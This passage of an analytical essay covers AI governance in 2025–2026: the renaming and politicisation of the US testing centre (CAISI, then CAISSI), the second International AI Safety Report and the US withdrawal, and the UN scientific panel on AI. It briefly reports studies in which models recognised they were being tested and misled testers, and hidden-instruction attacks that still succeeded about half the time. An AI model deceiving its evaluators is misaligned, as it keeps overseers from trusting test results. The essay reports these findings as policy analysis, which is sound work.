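The American government kept testing models for about a year after the renaming. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models.

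Developers often weaken or remove the safeguards on the models they give CAISI, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In testing, CAISI did more than its predecessor, which had signed agreements with only two companies.

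Outsiders see few of the institutes' evaluation results. In 2026, NIST highlighted only two evaluations of single models on its pages, covering DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open models from Chinese companies. AISI also tested both models. Assessment writers can review only published research, so they cannot use evaluations that stay inside the government.

Trump then created a second channel by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order opens with praise for his administration's refusal to burden the industry with regulation, then directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security. It presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced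 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the order's voluntary framework, which is the part that matters for testing. The government decides in a classified process which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give it access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. It does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to find out whether a model belongs in the covered category.

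The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work, and NIST is only consulted. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the framework would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run separately. By October CAISI had some role in it, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Even so, the order moved the lead on advanced models from a scientific agency that publishes guidelines to agencies that mostly work in secret.

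### A third name and a pull toward the White House

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director.

In the autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and on 4 October he put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. NIST had adopted the term by 30 September, when it last updated its general page on AI, *Super intelligence*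 (2017), which still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

The new usage is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. On CAISSI's page, "commercial SI systems" means the AI products that companies sell. Readers comparing American documents from 2025 and 2027 will have to remember that the subject is the same.

The change in who directs CAISSI is probably more important. According to Reuters, the technology news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had apparently invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time its director was fired. A White House official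 blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they come from different people and are consistent with each other.

Critics fear that politicians could soften or hide the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more attention and money.

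In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST has issued a guide under the CAISSI name on how to prepare for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it described it as an end to the centre's published research. An assessment, however, needs the test results more than it needs advice on good practice.

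In a statement to the Associated Press, the White House also pointed to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's members, whom Trump appointed, will report to him and need not consider other governments' views. A country with its own risk report has one more reason to stay away from an international one, as the United States did when it let its support for the Report lapse.

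### What changed in name and what changed in substance

| | AISI (Britain) | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, then CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| New name | February 2025 | June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| Reason given | The name should match the work | The old approach held back innovation |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, work with the defence laboratory | Reviews of foreign systems, opposition to foreign regulation |
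| Loss of human control | Still a subject of research | Absent from the listed tasks |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, before the increase of October 2026 | $10 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director |
| Results of model tests | Still published | Publication stopped by August 2026 |

In Britain the new name was largely presentational. The government added work on crime and defence, moved work on bias elsewhere, and otherwise paid for more of what AISI was already doing. Kyle's claim of continuity looks more credible now than it did in February 2025, when ministers were eager to talk about growth and had just declined to sign the Paris statement.

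The American renaming came with a new diplomatic task. Lutnick ordered the institute to protect American companies from other countries' rules, which conflicts with its earlier work on common ways to measure safety. The testing continued and even expanded, which suggests that officials who care about national security have their own use for it. The institute's standing as a scientific body suffered later, as it lost two directors, stopped publishing results and was pulled toward the White House. Those troubles began about ten months after the renaming in June 2025, so the new name is unlikely to have caused them. The administration's wish to manage AI policy from the centre is a likelier explanation.

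The removal of "safety" from the institutes' names is a poor guide to what they did afterwards. Both governments made the change within four months of each other, but by late 2026 the British institute was briefing the prime minister on loss of control, while the American institute could not publish a test report.

### The Network between the two

Both institutes belong to the Network, which started work in November 2024, while Biden was still president. The United States was the chair, and the hosts expected members to develop common testing methods.

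The two governments now want opposite things from international cooperation. AISI is responsible for sharing its findings with allies, and Burnham wants it to help draft standards that G20 countries could adopt during Britain's 2027 presidency. CAISI has to guard against foreign regulation and ensure that American standards prevail. Its list of tasks does not include work with the Network or joint tests with allied institutes.

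Some cooperation should still be possible, and technical staff may well find it easier than their ministers do. The two institutes can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on whether a government should act on the result, and both have an interest in comparing findings on the same Chinese models.

The Network looks much less suitable as a host for the Report than it did when Pouget and colleagues considered it in August 2024. Ten months later, the American institute had a new name and new instructions. A host needs members who want governments to hear about uncertain dangers as well as demonstrable ones. If the Network had taken over the secretariat in 2025, the American government would have had a say in running an assessment it no longer supported. Britain kept the Report instead, so the secretariat still depends on a single government, though one that funds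 it.

Policy specialists at a July 2026 meeting generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the AI safety institutes, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. These evaluators could keep publishing test results if a ministry told its own institute to stop.

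## The second International AI Safety Report without the United States

Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026, although nobody at the Paris summit had asked for another edition. Every government that had nominated an adviser for the first edition, in January 2025, also supported the second, except the United States.

### A second edition without a new mandate

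Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place the planning phase of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* between February and July 2025, starting in the month of the Paris summit. They trace their mandate to the 2023 Bletchley summit, but in practice they relied on Britain's January 2025 promise to keep providing the secretariat. On 4 July 2025 British officials updated the public list of Bengio's advisers, and on their page about his panel they announced that the second report would build on the first. No other government seems to have had to approve any of this.

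The edition's cost is unclear. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes Britain's contribution as commissioning the report and providing "operational support" through a secretariat inside AISI, but gives no sum. Britain must have paid at least the secretariat's AISI staff, since they work for the British government. Bengio and colleagues do not say who pays the members from Mila, the Montreal institute.

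The secretariat grew from ten people to fourteen despite AISI's renaming in February 2025. AISI's share rose from eight to nine and Mila's from two to five. Only three of AISI's original eight remained in February 2026. Mila's larger share makes the Report slightly less dependent on British officials.

Bengio also replaced the first edition's lead writers, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio during the planning and then stayed on as consultants.

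### Two updates in the autumn of 2025

The first edition was partly out of date when it was published. After its writers had finished, OpenAI shared early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front admitting that, until recently, he had thought one of these results was out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since his colleagues assessed the risks.

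The team responded to this problem with Key Updates, short reports on one part of the subject between full editions. In the foreword to the first, which the UK government published in October 2025, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update covered the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Within about a year, the software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had grown from those that would take a person 18 minutes to those that would take over two hours. The update also described laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers.

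The UK government published the second Key Update, on safeguards, in November 2025. Developers reported that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded less often than before. But skilled attackers still got through about half the time when given ten tries. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

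The updates also had a political use, though Bengio never gave it as a reason for publishing them. Without them, policymakers would have received nothing new from the Report for a year, and a short update can be published without a summit or a minister to introduce it. Bengio alone signed the forewords to both updates.

### How the United States left

The Trump administration initially stayed involved in the Report. By July 2025 it had replaced Saif Khan, the Biden administration's nominee to the panel, with Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. The department thus still had a representative a month after Lutnick remade the US AI Safety Institute. Most panel members were scientists or officials in charge of AI policy, but a lawyer would suit a government that mainly wanted to monitor the Report's wording.

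Both Key Updates give the number of nominating countries as 30. The February 2026 edition has 29, with the United States missing. If the updates' figures were current, the United States left between late November 2025 and the end of January 2026. That date is only probable, because the updates may have reused an old figure.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to sign the final version, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and no other part of the government has publicly explained the decision.

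The United States declined to endorse the second International AI Safety Report. "Sign" is a strong word for endorsement, which implies no agreement with the findings and would have committed the country to nothing.

Bengio and colleagues did not draw attention to the absence of the United States. In January 2025 they had referred to 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The second report refers mostly to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a reader who remembered the number 30 would not notice that a country had left. The abstract is clearer and gives the figure of 29 nations.

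### Why it may have left

The refusal fits a wider American withdrawal from international agreements and bodies. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Nine days after the Report came out, it voted against the UN panel.

The administration still supported some international texts on AI. In December 2025, around the time it probably left the Report, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Tanner and colleagues record that 34 other nations joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI at the group's second summit in June 2026. Washington seems willing to support international work on AI if it leads the work and likes the theme. The Report met neither condition, since Britain sponsored it and its title included the word "safety".

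American officials seem more likely to have objected to being associated with the Report at all than to particular passages. They had read the drafts, which contained material they could have disliked. The edition has a section on loss of control, which is not on the American testing centre's list of tasks. It also has a section on jobs, and Vance had told the Paris summit that AI would never replace workers. But a government's adviser can have a dissent from particular passages printed, as the Irish nominee did in 2024, and the Americans did not use this option.

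The late date could also have an ordinary explanation. A Commerce Department official can comment on drafts for months without anyone senior noticing, but a political appointee has to decide whether the country's name appears in print.

No other government followed the United States in leaving. Chile, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU each had an adviser on the Report's panel, and all still joined Pax Silica in June 2026. There is no public sign that Washington asked anyone else to leave, or that any government lost American goodwill by supporting the Report.

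### What the Report lost and what it kept

The Report lost its direct contact with the American government, and nobody in Washington now has a duty to share its findings. An adviser from the Commerce Department, which runs the American testing centre, could also have told the writers which test results were public or soon would be.

The report also lost some standing. In 2025 Bengio could claim that both leading AI powers, the United States and China, had backed the process, but now only China does. Another government raising a finding with American negotiators can't remind them that their own nominee worked on the text, though it can point out that American officials commented on it.

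Most of the American contributors stayed. Nine of the 33 writers in the 2026 edition worked at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and Harvard, down from 12 of 30 in the 2025 edition. The drop is small and probably unrelated to the US government's decision, since Bengio chooses the writers himself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second, so American industry was better represented after its government left. The Chinese developer Zhipu is missing from the 2026 list of reviewers.

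| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating countries | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Writers, including leads | 30, of whom 12 at American universities | 33, of whom 9 at American universities |
| Secretariat | 8 from AISI, 2 from Mila | 9 from AISI, 5 from Mila |
| Forewords by ministers | France and Britain (joint) | Britain; India |
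| Sections on particular risks | 13 | 8 |
| First page of the conclusion | 214 | 146 |

Bengio kept control of the text and the advisers had no veto, so the American refusal could not delay publication or force changes.

### A narrower scope

The 2026 edition is much shorter than its predecessor, mainly because it covers fewer risks. It omits bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. It adds sections on risks to human autonomy and on how societies can prepare for harm from AI. It also includes scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, because Bengio wanted policymakers to see more concretely what might happen by 2030.

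The cuts on bias and the environment would have pleased Washington, judging by what Vance said and refused to sign in Paris.

The cuts do not match the wishes of any one sponsor. They included market concentration and energy use, which the French organisers of the Paris summit had cared about, and the research gap, which matters to India, the next host. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although no section has that title. Bengio also kept the section on loss of control, which would have been foolish if he had wanted to please the Americans. Whatever the cuts were for, they did not keep the United States' support.

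Bengio's own explanation is that the Report should concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, because the uncertainty is greatest there and a careful review of the evidence helps most. This focus is closer to the original 2023 commission, which was about frontier AI, than the 2025 edition's was. His other reason is to complement the UN panel. He finished planning in July 2025 and the General Assembly created the panel only in August, but governments had promised it since September 2024, so he could reasonably expect it.

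The division of labour has worked so far. Tanner and colleagues summarise the UN panel's first report, which covers human rights, the environment and the economy. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Such a finding would once have gone in the International AI Safety Report's section on market concentration. But a minister who wants to know whether the danger to privacy has grown since January 2025 now has to compare two series with different authors and methods. The UN panel's mandate also lasts only three years. If the General Assembly lets it lapse, these subjects will have no regular assessment unless Bengio or his successor returns them to the Safety Report.

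In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that the AI news site Transformer published on the day of the launch, Bengio himself complained that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or to help politicians hold on to power. The 2026 edition would have been an obvious place to draw attention to these uses.

### Changes in wording

A few headings changed, and new evidence is a simpler explanation than the sponsors' influence, though a suspicious reader might connect the two. "Harm to individuals through fake content" became "AI-generated content and criminal activity". Britain had told AISI to work on crime a year before this change, but by late 2025 there were also more documented cases of fraud and blackmail using AI. "Manipulation of public opinion" became "Influence and manipulation", which drops the mention of public opinion, a delicate subject for an American government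 that regards much work on misinformation as censorship. By then, however, researchers, some of them at AISI, had run large experiments on how well AI systems persuade individuals.

The changes to the opening pages are better evidence of caution. The 2025 report printed each adviser's name and employer next to the country. The 2026 report lists only the countries and links to a website, although the paper still credits panel members such as Hiroaki Kitano, the Japanese nominee, as authors. The 2026 report also says that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The October update already included this statement, before the United States left. The statement was also true of the first edition and doesn't change the findings, but it makes it easier for a nervous government to stay on the list.

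The ministers' language changed most. In their joint foreword of 2025, Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz said there would be no adoption of AI without safety. In his 2026 foreword, Kanishka Narayan, a junior British minister, wrote about trust, adoption, security and growth. He did not use the word "risk", and used "safety" only in the Report's title. He was more direct in the press release, where he said the government was determined to keep people safe.

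Vaishnaw, writing for India, called safety and security "critical priorities". He praised the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that ministers had planned in Seoul but the Paris statement had omitted, and he called the world's methods for managing AI risk immature. India, the next summit's host, thus took the Report's contents more seriously in print than the Report's main sponsor did, though neither country's minister could change the text that followed.

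### The New Delhi summit

Narayan announced that the Report would be "showcased" at the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi later in February 2026. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect a treaty, but that summits help governments coordinate informally. He added that countries had a rational interest in an agreement on AI, as they had with nuclear weapons, but made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the Report's chair. The distinction matters because governments would have a reason to distrust the Report if its chair campaigned under its name.

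India's foreword did not guarantee the Report a place in the summit's results, and neither had France's in 2025. Unlike the Paris summit, however, the Indian summit set the series up to continue. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that it led to a New Delhi Declaration and the announcement of future hosts. Bengio's team again knows which governments will host the coming summits and can ask them for a foreword and a slot in the programme.

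Several of the people who make the Report are also trying to influence the summits. Bengio co-wrote that briefing with Benjamin Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry of the Mila part of the secretariat, and with Lucia Velasco and Stephen Casper, who wrote for the 2026 edition. They have an obvious interest in the series lasting.

### How governments have used it

Australia's use of the Report is the easiest to document. After July 2025 it filled its empty seat on the panel with Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that Australia's Department of Industry last updated in June 2026, names Zhu and the four Australian organisations that reviewed drafts. The department adds its own conclusion that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt suitable ways of managing the risks. The founders meant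 governments to use the Report in roughly this way.

The Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily used the Report as a source of praise. It highlighted the Report's description of China's AI safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, and noted that Chinese models were catching up with the leading closed models. This coverage was selective, but being able to quote the Report in its own favour gives the Chinese government a reason to keep nominating an adviser.

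The Report has also become a common starting point for discussion among specialists. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises a 2026 panel whose members used it to compare how different countries regulate AI. They praised the Report, then discussed gaps in technical safeguards and companies' weak incentives to close them. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises another discussion, in which the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe cited the Report as a way for countries without leading AI companies to contribute to safety. The departure of the United States may matter less to these countries than one would expect, because they can still influence the chair and were never going to influence Washington through the panel.

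Policy specialists at the July 2026 dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise said governments and international bodies were converging on a similar list of AI risks, including biological weapons, job losses and threats to personal autonomy. They partly credited the Report and the UN panel. Their remarks are anonymous, so nobody can check which governments they had in mind. Some of the agreement between the two assessments may reflect Bengio's role in both.

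It is harder to find a law or decision that would have been different without the Report, partly because governments had many other sources in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

### No announcement of a third edition

Neither Britain nor any other government had publicly announced a third edition by the autumn of 2026, and it is not known which summit it would be written for. The forewords to the second edition offer little guidance. In 2025 Kyle and Chappaz had promised to "maintain the momentum" behind the project, but in 2026 Narayan committed Britain to scientific collaboration and to AISI without mentioning another Report.

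Despite the silence, the series may not have ended. British officials never held a ceremony to commission the second edition, and Bengio had been planning it for about five months before they updated the list of advisers. The January 2025 promise to provide a secretariat had no end date, and AISI has since received more money.

The argument for stopping the Report would be that the UN panel now does similar work every year. But the UN panel's first report covers seven broad fields, while the Report follows the most capable systems closely and has published an update between editions. If it stopped, Britain would also have to decide what to do with a team of nine that few other governments could easily replace.

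The first two editions came out almost exactly a year apart. To keep that schedule, Bengio would have to publish the third in early February 2027, and his writers would already have to be working on it.

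## The UN scientific panel and the American vote against it

The United States left the Report without a public explanation, but it opposed the UN panel openly. On 12 February 2026 it forced the General Assembly to vote on the panel's 40 members, and lost 117 to 2. Six months earlier it had let the Assembly create the panel without a vote.

### From the Global Digital Compact to a resolution

The UN's advisory body on AI had proposed the panel as a counterpart to existing assessments of climate change and atomic radiation. It also recommended a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's findings, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact and left the terms for later negotiation.

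Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiation, which lasted eight months. Kenya spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often issues joint statements with China. According to CSIS, many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who now co-chairs the panel with Bengio, later said that independence had been contentious because poorer countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

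The negotiators also excluded military AI from the panel's scope. The exclusion was already in their fourth revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 17 July. The panel can therefore assess criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, but not armies' use of it to choose targets. The exclusion probably made the panel easier for the military powers to accept.

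### The terms of resolution 79/325

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

| Subject | Terms for the panel |
|---|---|
| Task | One summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on existing research, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"; thematic briefs as needed |
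| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years; no more than two with the same nationality or employer; no UN employees |
| Selection | An open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs elected by the members, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term |
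| Reporting | The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue; the co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year |
| Secretariat | UN staff, "within existing resources and mandates" |
| Other money | Voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and others, all made public |
| Renewal | The Assembly may decide on it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact |

The panel has a standing duty to report every year, which Bengio's Report has never had. Governments approve the list of members but not the text of its reports, so the panel avoids the line-by-line negotiation that slows the IPCC. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, which is less than the Group of 77 wanted.

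The conflict-of-interest rule requires only disclosure, so an expert with ties to an AI company may serve if they declare those ties.

The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days, ends with a summary written by its two co-chairs, and has no power to bind anyone. But the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The panel therefore supplies evidence, without prescribing policy, for a meeting that could eventually lead to rules.

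### The American silence in August 2025

On the day the Assembly created the panel, the American delegate asked for a vote on a different text, about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against it, with 114 in favour and 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The delegate argued that such work was redundant and distracted the UN from peace and security.

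The United States could have made the same complaint about the panel, but the UN's press summary of the General Assembly meeting, which is not a full transcript, mentions no American statement on the AI resolution. The Assembly recorded the resolution as adopted without a vote.

The silence is odd because the administration had already complained, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, that international governance efforts often promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also said that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. American officials may have thought that a panel with no members and no budget was not worth a fight. They may also have been unwilling to oppose 192 other governments on a text that only called for a summary of research.

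Adoption without a vote helped the panel's supporters, although it did not mean that every government liked the text. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, called the consensus "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. India's delegate later reminded the panel's co-chairs that governments had agreed its terms by consensus, and told them to keep to those terms. By February 2026 the panel legally existed, and the Assembly had only to decide whether to appoint the people on the list.

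### The American argument

The American government began to oppose UN work on AI only in Trump's second term. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That December, in Biden's last weeks as president, the United States convened the Security Council to discuss AI. Even Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

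Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set out the new position at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes him as saying that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that the responsible spread of AI would raise productivity, give people more power over their own lives and speed up science. He said broad regulation would stifle this progress and concentrate power, making it more likely that someone used AI "for tyranny and conquest". He described worries about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called 'existential risks'" as ideological fixations that hindered progress.

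Kratsios wanted American technology to become the world's benchmark instead, with other countries building their own AI industries on secure American infrastructure. Common standards would then spread through trade, without an international body having to write them. CSIS found no other country that opposed global governance at the debate. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day, the United States stayed away, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

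In February 2026, Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the American mission to the UN, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

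Lovelace also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). It would work with like-minded nations instead. Eight days later Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

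The charge of overreach is hard to apply to the panel. Its task is to summarise published research without prescribing policy, so it cannot regulate or stifle anything. The United States itself treated AI as within the UN's competence when it took its own resolution on AI to the General Assembly in 2024.

The charge fits the Global Dialogue better, since governance is its purpose. If the United States expects the Dialogue to lead to binding rules, it has some reason to oppose the panel that informs the Dialogue. Other governments have encouraged this expectation. Before the vote, Uruguay's delegate recalled the Group of 77's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks".

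The panel's design limits the danger of authoritarian influence, though the worry is reasonable in general. No country can have more than two of the 40 seats. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the cloud-computing specialist Wang Jian, and the two Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and the retired linguist Martha Palmer. CSIS points out that the United States could have countered Chinese influence by leading in UN bodies, but Kratsios preferred to reduce the role of those bodies.

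Lovelace's best-supported complaint was about transparency. Guterres wrote in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO, but he did not explain why they were chosen over the rest. Publishing the reasons would answer her complaint, with no need to reject the panel.

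### Why one state could not stop the appointments

Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

The United States could not block the list because every state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto. If the Security Council had made the appointments, the United States could have vetoed them.

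The Assembly also voted on all 40 names together, so a government that objected to one expert could not support the other 39 without accepting that expert too. Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, because of what it called his close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. It abstained, although it had joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel. Mexico's delegate regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole.

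The vote did not remove the panel's two American members, Kumar and Palmer. They serve in a personal capacity, unlike the government nominees who advise Bengio on the Report, and do not need their government's support to stay.

The United States was not boycotting the Assembly. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, and nobody asked for a vote. The Unit looks for waste and poor management in UN agencies.

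### What the panel's supporters wanted from it

The governments that voted for the panel wanted different things from it, as their speeches showed in August 2025, in February 2026 and on 19 June 2026, when the co-chairs first briefed the Assembly. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record of that briefing, contains some obvious errors in names but is clear enough on the main points.

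The Group of 77 wanted help with development. In the Group of 77 (2025) statement on the resolution, Iraq's delegate put capacity-building first among the group's priorities, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions that countries need to use AI. He also listed a say in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both the panel and the Dialogue. In June 2026 Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the group, asked about financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers, and whether the panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations".

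China's delegate told the General Assembly in February that capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the panel. In June the Chinese delegate warned against an AI "Iron Curtain", called for AI technology to be open-sourced and hoped for practical recommendations. These requests suit China, which sells cheaper technology abroad and objects to American export controls, but many developing countries made them too.

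The EU cared most about independence. At the vote in February, the delegate of Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, and called on the panel's members to uphold its scientific excellence and independence. In June the EU's delegate asked how the panel kept members' employers away from its deliberations and how it would report disagreements. She also proposed many subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity, children, the labour market and the malicious use of AI.

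Britain's requests were more procedural. In February its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, weigh evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those rules. In June its delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating other work, such as the International AI Safety Report. The question was partly about Britain's own interests, since it pays for much of that Report, and Bengio, who chairs it, was one of the two people being asked. Britain also wanted capacity-building to include scientific expertise and methods for evaluating AI, as well as infrastructure.

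The supporters also disagreed about recommendations. India belongs to the Group of 77, but its delegate wanted the panel to avoid "policy prescription" and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Switzerland agreed that recommendations were not the panel's job, but France's delegate encouraged the panel's members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

### The preliminary report

The members had less than five months after their appointment to prepare a report for the Geneva Dialogue. After a first meeting online, they split into seven working groups, and in April they met in person in Madrid. Bengio said most of them attended two or three meetings a week. A smaller editorial group with a volunteer from each working group handled urgent decisions, and any member could join its meetings.

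In Madrid the panel also discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion could hold up the panel's whole report. It decided that each member would review the full text at the end and could have a disagreement printed in the report, but could not veto it. No member asked for a dissent. The Report has a similar rule, except that its chair makes the final decision, while the panel decides by a majority of its 40 members.

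Ressa told the Assembly that the 40 members had moved toward the centre on contested points to reach agreement, so governments should treat the text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a fair warning, though it also allows anyone to claim that the members are privately more alarmed than they wrote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its first full annual report is due in 2027. According to the panel's page on the report, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, one for each working group, ranging from the science of AI to economics, human rights, security and child safety.

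Tanner and colleagues mention some of the panel's findings. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control these agents lag behind. The panel documents links between chatbots' flattery of users and severe harm to mental health. It also argues that the gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it.

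The panel's most general point is that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio told the Assembly that studies take months or years, while companies release their products without waiting for the results. He thought governments should accept the uncertainty and weigh how much is at stake in each risk.

The American government takes a very different view of uncertain dangers. Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an ideology, and the government's testing centre has instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Bengio, in the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), wrote that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. The American objection was probably not only to the UN,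 since a similar statement from a panel in Washington would also have been unwelcome.

### No recommendations

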